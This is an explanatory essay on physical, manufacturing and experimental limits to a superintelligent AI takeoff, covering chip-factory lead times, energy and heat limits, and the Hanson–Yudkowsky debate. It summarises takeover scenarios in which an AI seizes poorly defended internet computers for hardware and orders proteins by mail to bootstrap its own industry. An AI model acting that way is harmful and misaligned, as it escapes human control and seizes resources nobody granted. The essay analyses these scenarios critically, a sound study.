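# Physical and infrastructure constraints on what a superintelligent system can do

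## The question and the terms it needs

Superintelligence usually means an AI system that greatly outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Nobody has built one. People who study superintelligence disagree about how much it could do, and how soon, because it would still run on chips that fail, draw power from a grid, and depend on mines, factories and repair crews.

A system that could design a better computer chip in an hour would still need a factory to make it. A large modern chip factory can have 40,000 square metres of cleanroom and 2,000 machines, each with about 50 connections for process materials and utilities. Semiconductor Digest reports an industry executive's estimate that such a factory takes 38 months from permits and design to first production in the United States, and 34 months in Europe. One very large plant in Taiwan took about 20 months to build. Full output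 comes later. Under the schedule in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly speed up fab building in the US*, an Arizona factory would be ready in late 2027, make trial chips in 2028 and produce in volume in 2029.

Suppose human engineers need two years to design a chip, and work on the factory starts only when they finish. Cutting the design time to an hour makes that step about 17,500 times faster. But the wait for the first chip from a new American factory falls from 62 months to 38, so the whole job is only 1.6 times faster.

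Of course, the new design might suit a factory that already exists. Then the wait is much shorter, provided the factory has room.

### Terms

In 2026 the best chip factories have little spare capacity. Lapedus, in *Foundryecosystem Report*, describes acute shortages at the 3-nanometre generation of chip-making. AI chips moved to it between late 2025 and 2026, before most high-end phone and PC processors had moved to the next generation, so Apple, Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom are all competing for the same production lines. Those lines are a bottleneck, meaning an input whose limited supply sets the pace of a process, however plentiful the other inputs are. More chip designers would not ease Nvidia's shortage. Lead time is the wait between ordering something, such as a factory, and having it work.

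Compute is the amount of calculation available to train and run AI systems. A data centre that doubles its stock of identical chips doubles its compute. Effective compute adjusts compute for software efficiency, so a firm with 1,000 chips that finds an algorithm twice as efficient has the effective compute of 2,000 chips. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so going from 10 chips to 1,000 is an increase of two orders of magnitude. Doubling time is how long a growing quantity takes to double.

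Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, put these quantities together. They estimate that hardware gives about 1.5 times more compute per dollar each year, that spending on hardware grows about 2.5 times a year, and that algorithms get about 3 times more efficient. The three multiply:

1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

They round this down to a tenfold increase per year, which is a doubling time of about three and a half months. They also warn that each factor is uncertain and that the errors compound.

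Of the three factors, better hardware and more hardware have to come out of a factory, but better algorithms do not. If algorithms alone kept improving threefold a year, the chips on hand when work began on an American factory would do the work of about 32 times as many by the time the factory produced its first wafer. That pace is far from certain, since researchers need chips to test new algorithms, but the possibility explains why slow factory construction does not by itself mean slow AI progress.

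Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, or to transforming the world. Its length depends partly on how the end point is defined. Genewein and colleagues use a demanding definition of superintelligence, which excludes a program that is superhuman only at the board game Go. The system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and do so perhaps ten times faster.

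### Three questions that get run together

How fast does AI ability grow? How fast does that ability change the physical world? Does anything permanently stop either process? People often mistake a confident answer to one of these questions for an answer to the others.

AI systems can become much more capable while the physical world changes little. One recent feat that Genewein and colleagues list is the conversion of a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, which required no mining, shipping or installation. There could be a few years in which AI systems produce excellent designs for turbines and drugs faster than anyone can build or test them.

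Even if the best systems stopped improving tomorrow, they could still spread into nearly every workplace and change a great deal, because the computing they need would keep getting less expensive. The same report cautiously estimates that the computing cost of a fixed AI job falls by a factor of four each year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost a little under $1,000 in ten years.

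An industrial explosion is an extreme scenario for physical change, in which automated factories and robots build more factories and robots very fast. Self-sufficient AI means AI systems and machinery that could maintain and expand themselves if no humans were left. A system might be superintelligent for years before either came about.

### Delays, ceilings and ways around them

Constraints that time and investment can remove are delays, and those that nothing can remove are ceilings. The shortage of 3-nanometre production is a delay, because chipmakers can build more lines. The speed of light is a ceiling, because it sets a minimum time for a signal to cross an ocean, regardless of money or ingenuity.

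Most cases are harder to sort. Genewein and colleagues draw nearly the same line, between "frictions" that slow AI progress and blockers that halt it, but they don't say which side most of their list falls on. Shortages of training data, money or energy could each turn out either way, as could the tendency of research to get harder as a field matures. Other constraints limit how quickly a result can be reached but not what can eventually be achieved. They count "real time" among the fundamental limits because an experiment on a living organism or an economy can't be sped up if nobody can simulate it well enough.

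The factory figures show how much of a delay can lie outside physics. Semiconductor Digest puts American construction costs at about twice the Taiwanese level, while the process equipment costs much the same in both places. So the equipment probably does not explain most of the 18 months between the two building times. Permits, labour and practice are likelier causes, and people can change those. (The comparison is rough. The American figure starts from permitting, and the Taiwanese one may not.)

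Someone who runs into a constraint can do five things about it.

| Way around | Everyday example | For an AI system short of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Use less of the input | Take shorter showers when the hot water is low | Run a more efficient algorithm |
| Substitute another | Cook with oil when the butter is gone | Run on older chips or another maker's |
| Keep spares | Carry a spare tyre | Hold chips in reserve for when others fail |
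| Move elsewhere | Drive to the next town when the shop is shut | Copy the program and its memory to another data centre |
| Build more | Add a classroom to a crowded school | Put up a new factory |

The five options differ greatly in speed. Software can move to another data centre quickly if one has free capacity. Spares work at once, but only for those who bought them beforehand. Building more is slow, but it is the only option that adds to the world's stock of chips. When every data centre is full and every algorithm is already efficient, the remaining limit is how long it takes to build more.

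A delay can also matter as much as a ceiling to someone in a hurry. Three years is short in the history of technology, but it is longer than some proposed takeoffs.

### How the argument began

The idea of runaway improvement in machine intelligence goes back to the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, and so on, leading to an "intelligence explosion". organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s* includes his forecast that somebody would more likely than not build the machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did. In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the idea in a long series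 of blog posts, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky expected a single AI project to improve itself abruptly and outgrow everyone else. Hanson thought this possible but unlikely, and expected gains to spread through the whole economy as they had with farming and industry. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the possible speeds of a takeoff to superintelligence their usual names. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely.

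Good's argument relies on machines designing better machines. A better design is nearly enough for software, since a finished program can run the same day, but a chip still has to be manufactured after its design is finished, which takes time.

Bostrom handled the gap with a simple formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how poorly the system responds to that effort. Bostrom suggested that recalcitrance could be low for hardware, because a project can buy much more of it and a surge in demand would lead to new supply. One comment in the reading group's discussion objected that a project was unlikely to reach human level without already having bought that extra hardware. The objection looks right in hindsight, since AI developers bought chips on a huge scale well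 before anyone had a superintelligence. The surge in demand has so far left a queue at the factories, and the new supply that is coming will take years to arrive.

Hanson and Yudkowsky sometimes measured different things. Yudkowsky was mostly describing growth in ability, while Hanson was counting what that ability could produce. Hanson took Yudkowsky to mean growth of over twenty orders of magnitude within about a week, which is at least 66 doublings (Hanson wrote sixty), or one every two and a half hours. Yudkowsky replied that this did not sound right, except perhaps for the last stretch, after the AI had molecular manufacturing. He pictured some years of work to reach a critical point, then two to six orders of magnitude of improvement, then more. He added that a takeoff of two years would serve his argument as well as one of a week. Hanson then explained that he had meant total capacity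 to do things, "something like economic product".

### Two positions

On one view, enough intelligence turns most physical limits into short delays. Yudkowsky expected an AI to improve itself until it came close to the limits of its existing hardware, then take over poorly defended computers on the internet for more, so it would not need new chip factories, at least at first. He thought scientists waste so much effort on red herrings and pet ideas that the thinking part of research could go at least a thousand times faster. For manufacturing, he pointed to ribosomes, the parts of a living cell that assemble proteins, as general-purpose molecular factories that can already copy themselves. Laboratories order custom proteins by mail, and on this view a clever enough AI could do the same and start its own industry from there without a cleanroom or a permit.

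Genewein and colleagues make a similar but more sober argument. They cite an estimate that keeping chips improving at the historical rate now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training that many people takes years, but running 20 times as many copies of an artificial researcher might take hours if the owner gave them priority on existing machines, or weeks if new machines had to be installed.

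The opposing view is that physical and institutional processes set the pace of progress, however intelligent the system is. The writer Kevin Kelly has argued that faster thought would not speed up progress very much, because something slower would soon become the bottleneck. An example in *Superintelligence 6*, written for a different purpose, illustrates the arithmetic. If Google's staff spend 0.5% of their working hours on searches, making search 10% faster saves 0.05% of their time, and even instant search would save only 0.5%. How much a superintelligence speeds things up therefore depends on how much of the work is thinking. Genewein and colleagues concede that the many artificial researchers they envisage would still have to run experiments, and they write that manufacturing better chips "cannot be sped up arbitrarily".

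Hanson's reasons had more to do with how production works. Manufacturers often do not know how they achieve the quality they do, so there are no instructions an AI could read to reproduce it. Useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users. Large plants also produce more cheaply. In bulk processing, output grows roughly with the volume of the equipment and cost with its surface area, so equipment twice as long, wide and high handles eight times as much for about four times the money. That favours a few large sites, which are hard to build quickly and harder to build in secret. Institutions can also slow growth. Epoch AI's 2023 review, *Explosive Growth from AI*, found that standard growth models often predict explosive growth once AI can replace human labour on most tasks, but that intense regulation could be enough to prevent it.

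The two views conflict most directly over the mail-order proteins. Hanson answered that Yudkowsky was assuming extreme intelligence, since his week-old machine already knew how to turn a few proteins into an industry stronger than the rest of the world. The dispute depends on how much of that knowledge can be worked out from what people have already written, and how much comes only from trial and error. For leading-edge chips, the present record favours Hanson. It is much weaker evidence about proteins, because nobody has attempted what Yudkowsky described.

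### What the evidence can settle

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break podcast interviews about AI into separate premises. On the risk of human extinction, opposing speakers disagreed about forecasts and about what causes what, but rarely about current facts. The dispute about bottlenecks seems similar. If so, another measurement of how long a factory takes to build will change few minds unless it also tests a belief about causes.

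Physics provides the evidence that is closest to certain. A limit such as the speed of light applies to every possible system, but it may be so far above anything in use that it rules out very little. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that their list of fundamental limits does not show whether a superintelligence could cure ageing. Arguments and simulations can show that a shortcut is conceivable or that it works in simulation, but someone still has to test it in the real world. An economic model shows what follows from its assumptions, and its results depend heavily on how easily one input can replace another in the model.

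Accounts of production can establish how fast machines could make more machines by known methods, but they provide little evidence about methods a superintelligence has yet to invent. Records from working data centres and construction sites are the most solid measurements available, but they cover only present equipment used by humans. Forecasts collect the judgement of informed people, which is useful but can be wrong. Good, who was as well informed as anyone in 1965, thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably be built in the twentieth century. Historical cases are complete, but none involved a superintelligence, and someone has to choose which ones are comparable. Hanson chose farming and industry, while Yudkowsky chose the origin of life and the origin of the human mind.

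## Physics and mathematics: the limits nothing can remove

Every computer gives off heat, and for one kind of step physics sets a minimum. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing a bit, the smallest unit of information, releases at least this much energy:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvin, and ln 2 is about 0.693. At room temperature (300 kelvin), the minimum is 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

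A bit that could hold either 0 or 1 always holds 0 after it is erased, so the memory has fewer possible states. The second law of thermodynamics requires the surroundings to gain at least as much disorder as the memory lost, and they gain it as heat. Cooling the chip does not help on Earth. An erasure at 3 kelvin would release a hundredth of the heat it would at room temperature, but even a perfect refrigerator would use all the energy saved to pump that heat out to a warm room.

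### What a gigawatt could pay for

A site that draws one gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, has a billion joules to spend each second. At Landauer's limit it could pay for

10⁹ ÷ (2.87 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁹ erasures per second.

Today's chips are far from this limit. According to NVIDIA, which designs most of the leading AI chips, a 100-megawatt site can hold 40,000 of its current Rubin chips and perform 7 × 10²⁰ operations a second while training an AI system. Each operation is an addition or multiplication of two 8-bit numbers. Ten such sites would draw a gigawatt and perform 7 × 10²¹ operations a second.

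Comparing the two figures requires a guess at how many bits an operation erases. An operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and produces one, so it erases eight bits. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of very capable AI, rounds this up to ten in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) to allow for intermediate steps. At ten bits per operation, a gigawatt could power 3.5 × 10²⁸ operations a second, five million times as many as the Rubin chips perform.

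Conventional chips could close only a small part of that gap. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, worked out where the energy goes. A transistor running close to Landauer's limit would flip at random from heat alone, and making it reliable probably costs 10 to 100 times more energy. One operation on 4-bit numbers takes somewhere between 30 and 3,000 transistor switches. Signals also have to charge the wires they travel along, and the energy this takes per centimetre of wire at a given voltage has barely changed in the past decade or two. (They give Landauer's minimum as 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which is kT without the ln 2, but the slip is too small to affect their result.)

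When they combined plausible ranges for all these quantities, their central estimate was that conventional chips could become about 207 times more efficient than the H100, NVIDIA's leading chip in 2023, with an uncertainty of roughly a factor of five either way. Rubin does not appear to have reached this limit. NVIDIA's 4-bit figure for a whole Rubin site is about 1/340 of the estimated maximum, though some of the site's power goes to equipment other than the chips.

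### Computing without erasing

Landauer's limit applies only to erasure, so a computer that never erased anything could go below it. The physicist Charles Bennett showed how such a reversible computer could work. It calculates the answer, copies it to a blank part of memory, and then runs the calculation backwards. This returns its working memory to the original state, so nothing needs to be erased.

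Clearing memory by running a calculation backwards takes extra steps and extra memory. Suppose a calculation has four stages, each worked out from the one before, and the machine has room to store three results. It works out stages 1 and 2, then clears stage 1 by running the first step backwards from the original input. From stage 2 it works out 3 and 4, then clears 3. Stage 4 is the answer, but stage 2 is still in memory, and clearing it requires stage 1 again. So the machine recalculates stage 1, clears 2, and clears 1, for a total of nine moves. *Energy-optimal scheduling for clocked reversible computing* (Thumann and Soloveichik, 2026) reports that each additional storage slot doubles the length of calculation the machine can finish with no intermediate results left in memory, but nearly triples the number of moves. It also proves that, with limited memory, the way to use the least energy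 on a long calculation is to repeat a block of reversible steps followed by one erasure. If an erasure uses no more energy than a reversible step, the machine should erase every intermediate result.

Reversible machines also have to run slowly, since their heat loss approaches zero only as each step takes longer and longer. Thornton (2026), in *RENESIS*, describes software that converts ordinary circuit designs into circuits of this kind, which recover their electric charge instead of dumping it. The energy such a circuit loses in one step is roughly

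(RC ÷ t) × CV²

where R is electrical resistance, C is capacitance (how much charge the circuit holds per volt), V is the voltage and t is the time the step takes. If the step takes ten times as long, the circuit loses a tenth of the energy. Past some point slowing down stops helping, because current leaks away the whole time.

If a large AI site ran each chip at a tenth of its speed, and each step then used a tenth of the energy, each chip would draw a hundredth of the power. The site could then run 100 times as many chips on the same supply and do ten times as much calculation in total. This would suit an owner with plenty of chips and little electricity, but it would make little sense while chip production is the bottleneck. Thornton does not expect general-purpose processors to work this way. The approach suits repetitive arithmetic that keeps the hardware busy, which is much of what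 AI chips do. It could also be useful long before chips approach Landauer's limit, since ordinary switching now uses about a million times the minimum energy.

### How much room is left

Forethought has estimated how far AI could go before physics stopped it, measured in orders of magnitude of effective compute.

| Source of growth | Starting point | End point | Room (orders of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|---|
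| Better software | A future model trained with 10²⁹ operations | The training efficiency of the human brain, then 4 to 10 orders beyond it | About 12 |
| Better chips | 10¹³ operations per joule | 3 × 10¹⁹, which is Landauer's limit at ten erasures per operation | About 6 |
| More chips, on Earth | 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity goes to AI | 10–30%, in a solar-powered economy with 3,000 times today's energy | About 5 |
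| More chips, in space | All the energy Earth-based solar could supply | The Sun's entire output | About 9 more |

The rows multiply, so their orders of magnitude add up to 23 on Earth and 32 with the whole Sun. Ability, however, has grown much more slowly than effective compute. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the remaining room for software improvement is worth about four jumps the size of the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, if the recent relationship between compute and ability holds. The essay gives 13 orders of magnitude for software in its summary and 12 in its main text, but the estimate is so rough that the difference hardly matters.

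The software row has the weakest support. It starts from Forethought's guess, made in March 2025, about how much computing GPT-6 would use, which assumed that the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-6 would match the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Forethought then put a human lifetime of learning at 10²⁴ operations and treated each operation in the brain as exactly as useful as one in the machine, which gives a gap of five orders of magnitude. The rest of the estimate comes from a judgement that software could improve on the brain by another 4 to 10 orders. There are sensible reasons to expect some improvement: people spend little of their lives in focused study, they have to coordinate through language, and evolution searched blindly under biological constraints. But none of these reasons yields a number, and the low and high ends of the resulting range, 9 and 15 orders of magnitude, differ by a factor of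 a million.

No law of physics sets the limit in the software row either, so the true figure could be well above or below Forethought's range. The comparison with the brain suggests that current software is a long way from the limit. A gigawatt of Rubin chips at full speed would perform 10²⁴ operations in under two and a half minutes, and nobody can train a system in that time to do everything an adult can. Genewein and colleagues estimate that algorithms improve threefold each year, and at that rate an improvement of 12 orders of magnitude would take about 25 years.

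The chip row rests on firmer physics, but Ho and colleagues estimate that conventional chips can achieve only about two of its six orders of magnitude. The other four depend on devices that nobody has built, which would need to work reliably with almost no energy to spare.

The Earth row multiplies 100 by 3,000 to get 300,000, where the 3,000 is a multiple of today's energy use. Humanity now uses about 20 terawatts, and 3,000 times that is 60,000 terawatts, about half of all the sunlight the planet absorbs. Solar panels that turned a fifth of the light into electricity could not supply that much even if they covered every ocean and continent. The figure is defensible as an upper bound, but not as a prediction of what a takeoff would reach.

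### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, which the Earth has to radiate into space. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, put world energy use at 633 exajoules a year, which is about 20 terawatts. The planet absorbs roughly 121,000 terawatts of sunlight. Six doublings of human energy use would come to

20 × 2⁶ = 1,280 terawatts,

or just over 1% of that. A one-gigawatt data centre adds almost nothing, since it would take about 1.2 million of them to reach 1%.

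Murphy's *Limits to economic growth* gives a formula for the effect on temperature. The heat a planet radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so 1% more heat requires a temperature only about a quarter of a percent higher. That is around 0.6 °C before feedbacks such as melting ice, which would add to the warming. If energy use kept growing at 2.3% a year, close to its historical rate, Murphy finds that the surface would reach the boiling point of water in just over 400 years.

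Murphy uses this to argue that growth must stop, and considers it implausible that the economy would ever get so far. He points out that population growth and fossil fuels have driven the growth in energy use, and that neither will last. The argument is sensible for an economy of people, but it would not apply to an industrial explosion, where machines would use much of the power.

Nachtrieb and Smith get a much shorter time to boiling, 67 years, by assuming that all human energy use grows 15% a year from the start, a rate taken from data centres. Data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, so even if they kept growing at 15%, they would need another 28 years or more to catch up with everything else. Nachtrieb and Smith also count all of that electricity as AI's, whereas Forethought attributes only 10–20% of data centres to AI. (Smith works for Blue Origin, a rocket company,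 and the paper recommends collecting solar energy in space.) The basic arithmetic of doubling is still right, whoever uses the energy.

Solar power, the usual reply, can put off the heating problem, but only if people choose sites where the panels absorb little more sunlight than the surface they cover. Burning coal or fusing hydrogen releases heat that would otherwise have stayed locked up, while solar panels add heat by absorbing sunlight that would otherwise have been reflected. If a panel absorbs 90% of the light that falls on it and the pale desert underneath would have absorbed 60%, the extra 30% is new heat, which is more than the 20% or so that the panel turns into electricity. Over dark ocean, the new heat would be close to zero. Solar power also has a limit, because about 13 doublings from today, human energy use would equal all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

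Machines could also leave Earth. A computer in orbit radiates its heat into space without warming the Earth, and the Sun gives off about two billion times as much light as the Earth intercepts, enough for another 31 doublings. But at 60 °C a flat radiator sheds only about 700 watts per square metre from each side, so a one-gigawatt computer would need roughly 0.7 square kilometres of radiator, which somebody would have to launch or make in space.

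### Distance, prediction and proof

Light travels 16 centimetres in a vacuum during one clock cycle of an H100, so chip designers have to keep the parts of a processor close together. Ho and colleagues note that spacing the wires further apart would save energy but make signals travel further. A signal takes at least 67 milliseconds to reach the far side of the Earth, and in that time the same chip goes through about 120 million cycles. A signal between solar collectors on opposite sides of the Sun, at the Earth's distance from it, would take more than a quarter of an hour. A system spread that widely could still be very capable, but its parts would have to do most of their work independently.

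Chaos limits what anyone can predict. In a chaotic system, such as the atmosphere, a tiny error in the starting measurements keeps doubling until the forecast is useless. How far ahead a forecast can reach depends on the number of doublings:

useful range = doubling time × log₂(largest tolerable error ÷ starting error)

If the errors in a weather forecast double every two days, a forecast that starts with an error of one kilometre will stay within a tolerance of 1,000 kilometres for about ten doublings, or 20 days. Instruments a thousand times more accurate would add only another 20 days. In the real atmosphere they would help even less, because errors grow faster at small scales than at large ones. Meteorologists usually put the limit for forecasting day-to-day weather at about two weeks.

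Many current forecasts, however, fall well short of their limits. AFP reported in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that Google DeepMind's hurricane model makes three-day forecasts that are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. A superintelligence might gain several more days. It could not predict whether it will rain in Paris on a given afternoon next year, but it may not need to, because a system that can keep measuring and correcting course has less use for long forecasts. A thermostat, for example, controls a room's temperature by responding to measurements, without a forecast.

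Mathematics sets another kind of limit. For some tasks, there is a proof that no method can take fewer than a certain number of steps, and this applies to every possible intelligence. The clearest recent example is multiplying square matrices (grids of numbers), which makes up most of the calculation AI systems do. The method taught in schools takes about n³ multiplications for two grids with n rows and n columns. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen reduced this to about n^2.81, and by 2024 others had brought the exponent down to about 2.371. Many researchers expected the best achievable exponent to be 2, which is the lowest possible because the result has n² entries to fill in.

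The exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. In October 2026 OpenAI published a method that reaches it, and *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) soon gave an independent proof that constructs the algorithm explicitly. In November OpenAI proved that no method has a lower exponent, and formalised that result in Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains the strategy, a proof by contradiction. If a faster algorithm existed, someone could use it repeatedly to shrink networks that check whether the items in a list are all different. A separate proof shows that those networks cannot shrink below a certain size, so the faster algorithm cannot exist.

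OpenAI's paper also gives a minimum for grids of any particular size, which is n^(9/4) ÷ 2 multiplications or divisions, even if additions are free. The Lean version covers the exponent but not this exact minimum. For grids of 10,000 by 10,000 it works out as follows:

- The school method takes 10¹² multiplications.
- No method can take fewer than 5 × 10⁸.

At this size, a better algorithm could cut the number of multiplications by a factor of at most 2,000. In practice the gain would be much smaller, and Maier expects no change to everyday computing, because the exponent describes how the count grows for very large grids and does not cover anything else that makes a method slow on a real machine.

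A proved lower bound is an absolute limit on a precisely stated task, but people can often change the task. The proof here covers exact multiplication of arbitrary matrices. It doesn't rule out building a working AI system that accepts approximate answers, uses matrices that are mostly zeros, or multiplies fewer matrices.

### Which limits a takeoff would reach

The speed of light already constrains computers, and chaos already constrains forecasts, but AI has improved quickly anyway. The nearest energy limit is the one on conventional chips. Ho and colleagues cite a doubling of efficiency every 2.7 years, and at that pace a 207-fold improvement would take about 21 years. If AI made chip research ten times faster, the designs might be finished in about two years, before an American factory begun at the same time could make them. The limit applies to one way of making chips, so by the definitions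 used here it is a delay, provided that something such as reversible computing can replace conventional chips.

Ability could therefore grow a great deal before physics stopped it. Even if Forethought's software estimate were too high by six orders of magnitude, there would still be room for a millionfold improvement in software on existing chips, and no known theorem rules it out. Whether AI systems could find those improvements quickly without more chips for their experiments is a separate question.

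How soon waste heat becomes a limit depends on how fast the physical economy grows. At the historical growth rate, human energy use would reach 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs in about 180 years, long after any AI takeoff now under discussion. If machines doubled the world's energy use every year, and that energy added new heat, it would reach the same level in six years. Whether energy use could double that fast depends on mines, factories and how long a solar panel takes to generate as much energy as was used to make it.

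## Arguments, simulations and trials: can thinking replace physical experiments?

Physics allows much better chips, but most of the possible improvement depends on devices that nobody has built. A superintelligence might design such a device in an afternoon, but if the only way to find out whether it works is to make one and measure it, the system would have to wait for the factory and the instruments. How long it waits depends on how many experiments it needs, how many it can run at once, and how long each one takes.

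### How much existing data can reveal

In the short story *That Alien Message* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that a superintelligence would need very few experiments. The stars begin to flicker, sending one bit of information per second, and after about seven weeks people on Earth have received some four million bits. The average IQ in this world is 140, and people as brilliant as Einstein are common. The bits encode a picture of another universe, and more pictures follow at ten-year intervals. By the third, physicists have worked out much of how objects there move. Over a very long time, their descendants learn how the senders think, get onto the senders' computer network, and order the local equivalent of proteins by mail to build tiny machines. For the senders, only three days have passed since they began talking to humanity. The humans represent a fast AI, and the slow senders represent people.

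Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used only a tiny part of what the available data could reveal. He claims that a superintelligence watching a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple, though it might think Newton's theory more likely.

Information theory does allow a lot of learning from little data. Each new bit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by how likely they are, so

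bits needed = log₂(number of equally likely possibilities)

Chemists have estimated that about 10³³ molecules might work as drugs. Picking out one of them takes 110 bits, about as much as 14 characters of text. A photograph contains far more bits than that, but a picture of an apple does not show which molecule shrinks a tumour. Yudkowsky acknowledges in the same essay that data provides no information about a quantity it is not correlated with.

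The apple is a doubtful example. The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, considers the claim wrong or at least misleading, and a rough calculation shows one problem. An apple dropped from rest falls about two centimetres between the first and third frames of an ordinary webcam video. Newton's theory and Einstein's disagree about that distance by roughly one part in a billion, less than the width of an atom. A superintelligence could still think of general relativity, which is all Yudkowsky claimed, but the video would give it no reason to prefer Einstein's theory to Newton's simpler one.

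Existing data is much more useful when somebody has already measured the right thing. General relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915, explained a small drift in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades. The website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses this case in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, and argues that careful thinkers could accept the theory before the solar eclipse of 1919 provided a new test. (The essay says the test took eight years, which is right only if one counts from Einstein's early work on the effect in 1911.)

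Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but did not detect it until 2012, after they had built a collider powerful enough to produce it. More intelligence might have got the collider built sooner, but no amount of thought about the measurements available in 1964 would have settled whether the particle existed.

### Tests that take calendar time

Kevin Kelly calls the belief that intelligence alone can solve such problems "thinkism", in his essay of that name. He predicts that "not much" will happen the day after a smarter-than-human AI appears. Kelly argues that nobody could work out how cells age by reading every paper on the subject, because the papers don't contain enough of the right data. Collecting more means waiting for cells to grow and age at their own speed. Simulated cells would run faster, but someone would have to check the simulation against real ones.

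That is a good argument against an overnight transformation. It does not support Kelly's larger conclusion that nobody alive needs to worry about a singularity. Kelly expects AI to speed up discovery significantly but gives no figure, and a tenfold speedup would be consistent with everything the essay says about cells.

The first step of the mail-order protein scenario that Kelly attacks, solving protein folding, has also partly come true. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold can now predict the shapes of most natural proteins from their sequences. It learned from shapes that laboratories had spent decades measuring, so it depended on many earlier experiments. Knowing a protein's shape is also different from knowing what it does. Hall (2026), in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, points out that scientists still have to make a protein and test it in a living system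 to check a prediction about its function.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that extra intelligence is worth less when something else is in short supply, such as data, time for experiments, or permission to run them. He borrowed the idea from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, so hiring more pilots does little good once it has run out of planes. Amodei guessed that powerful AI could still make biology advance about ten times faster, fitting 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten.

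He starts by observing that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, accounts for more than half of progress in biology. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many of the discoveries could also have come sooner. Biologists had known about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool.

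CRISPR is good evidence that valuable ideas can go unnoticed in existing data. It is weaker evidence for a factor of ten, because the list contains only successes. Other ideas may have looked as promising and then failed in the laboratory, and a more intelligent researcher would have had to test some of them too.

Amodei was very sceptical that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, yet he was open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten. The two views fit together because some experiments have to wait for the results of others:

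shortest possible time = number of rounds that must follow one another × length of one round

Suppose developing a new treatment requires ten rounds of mouse experiments, each lasting three months and designed from the results of the one before. The experiments will take two and a half years, no matter how many laboratories work on them. But a thousand laboratories could develop a thousand such treatments in the same time.

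Better ideas can shorten some tests. Drug trials are large and slow partly because most drugs barely work, and a small benefit is hard to tell from chance. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the size of the effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. Amodei points out that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and thinks two might have been enough. A trial of a drug against ageing could still take decades unless researchers found an early sign that reliably predicts how long people will live.

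### Ways to wait less

Yudkowsky's side now concedes that even very fast thinkers would sometimes have to wait for results. The essay on the book's website argues that they would find ways to wait less, and people already use most of the methods it suggests.

| Way to wait less | Example | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Simulate | Train a robot's controls in a simulated world | The simulation leaves out something important |
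| Run many quick, unreliable tests | Try a drug on thousands of cell cultures | All the tests share the same error |
| Ask many questions at once | Fill a space probe with instruments | The effects are too tangled to separate |
| Build for every likely answer | Prepare a satellite's clock for both Newton's physics and Einstein's | There are too many possible answers |
| Invent a faster method | Improve gene-sequencing machines halfway through a project | The new method takes too long to develop and check |

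The Human Genome Project (last row) finished two years ahead of its 15-year schedule. Its scientists mapped most of the genome in the final two years, using better methods and equipment. This is strong evidence against treating the length of an experiment as fixed.

Quick, unreliable tests can give a reliable answer when combined. If a test is right 70% of the time, the majority result of 25 such tests is right about 98% of the time. This works only if the tests' errors are independent. Repeating an experiment on 10,000 mice, for example, will not reveal a side effect that only humans get.

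The row on simulation is the most disputed. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* argues that the data an AI would need to practise most skills does not exist, and that simulation cannot supply it, partly because AI researchers could not judge success at a task they do not yet understand. This seems too pessimistic for some fields and roughly right for others. Engineers can simulate airflow over a wing because they know the equations and can check the results in a wind tunnel. Nobody has equations for a whole human body, so a simulated drug trial would repeat whatever mistakes its makers had built in.

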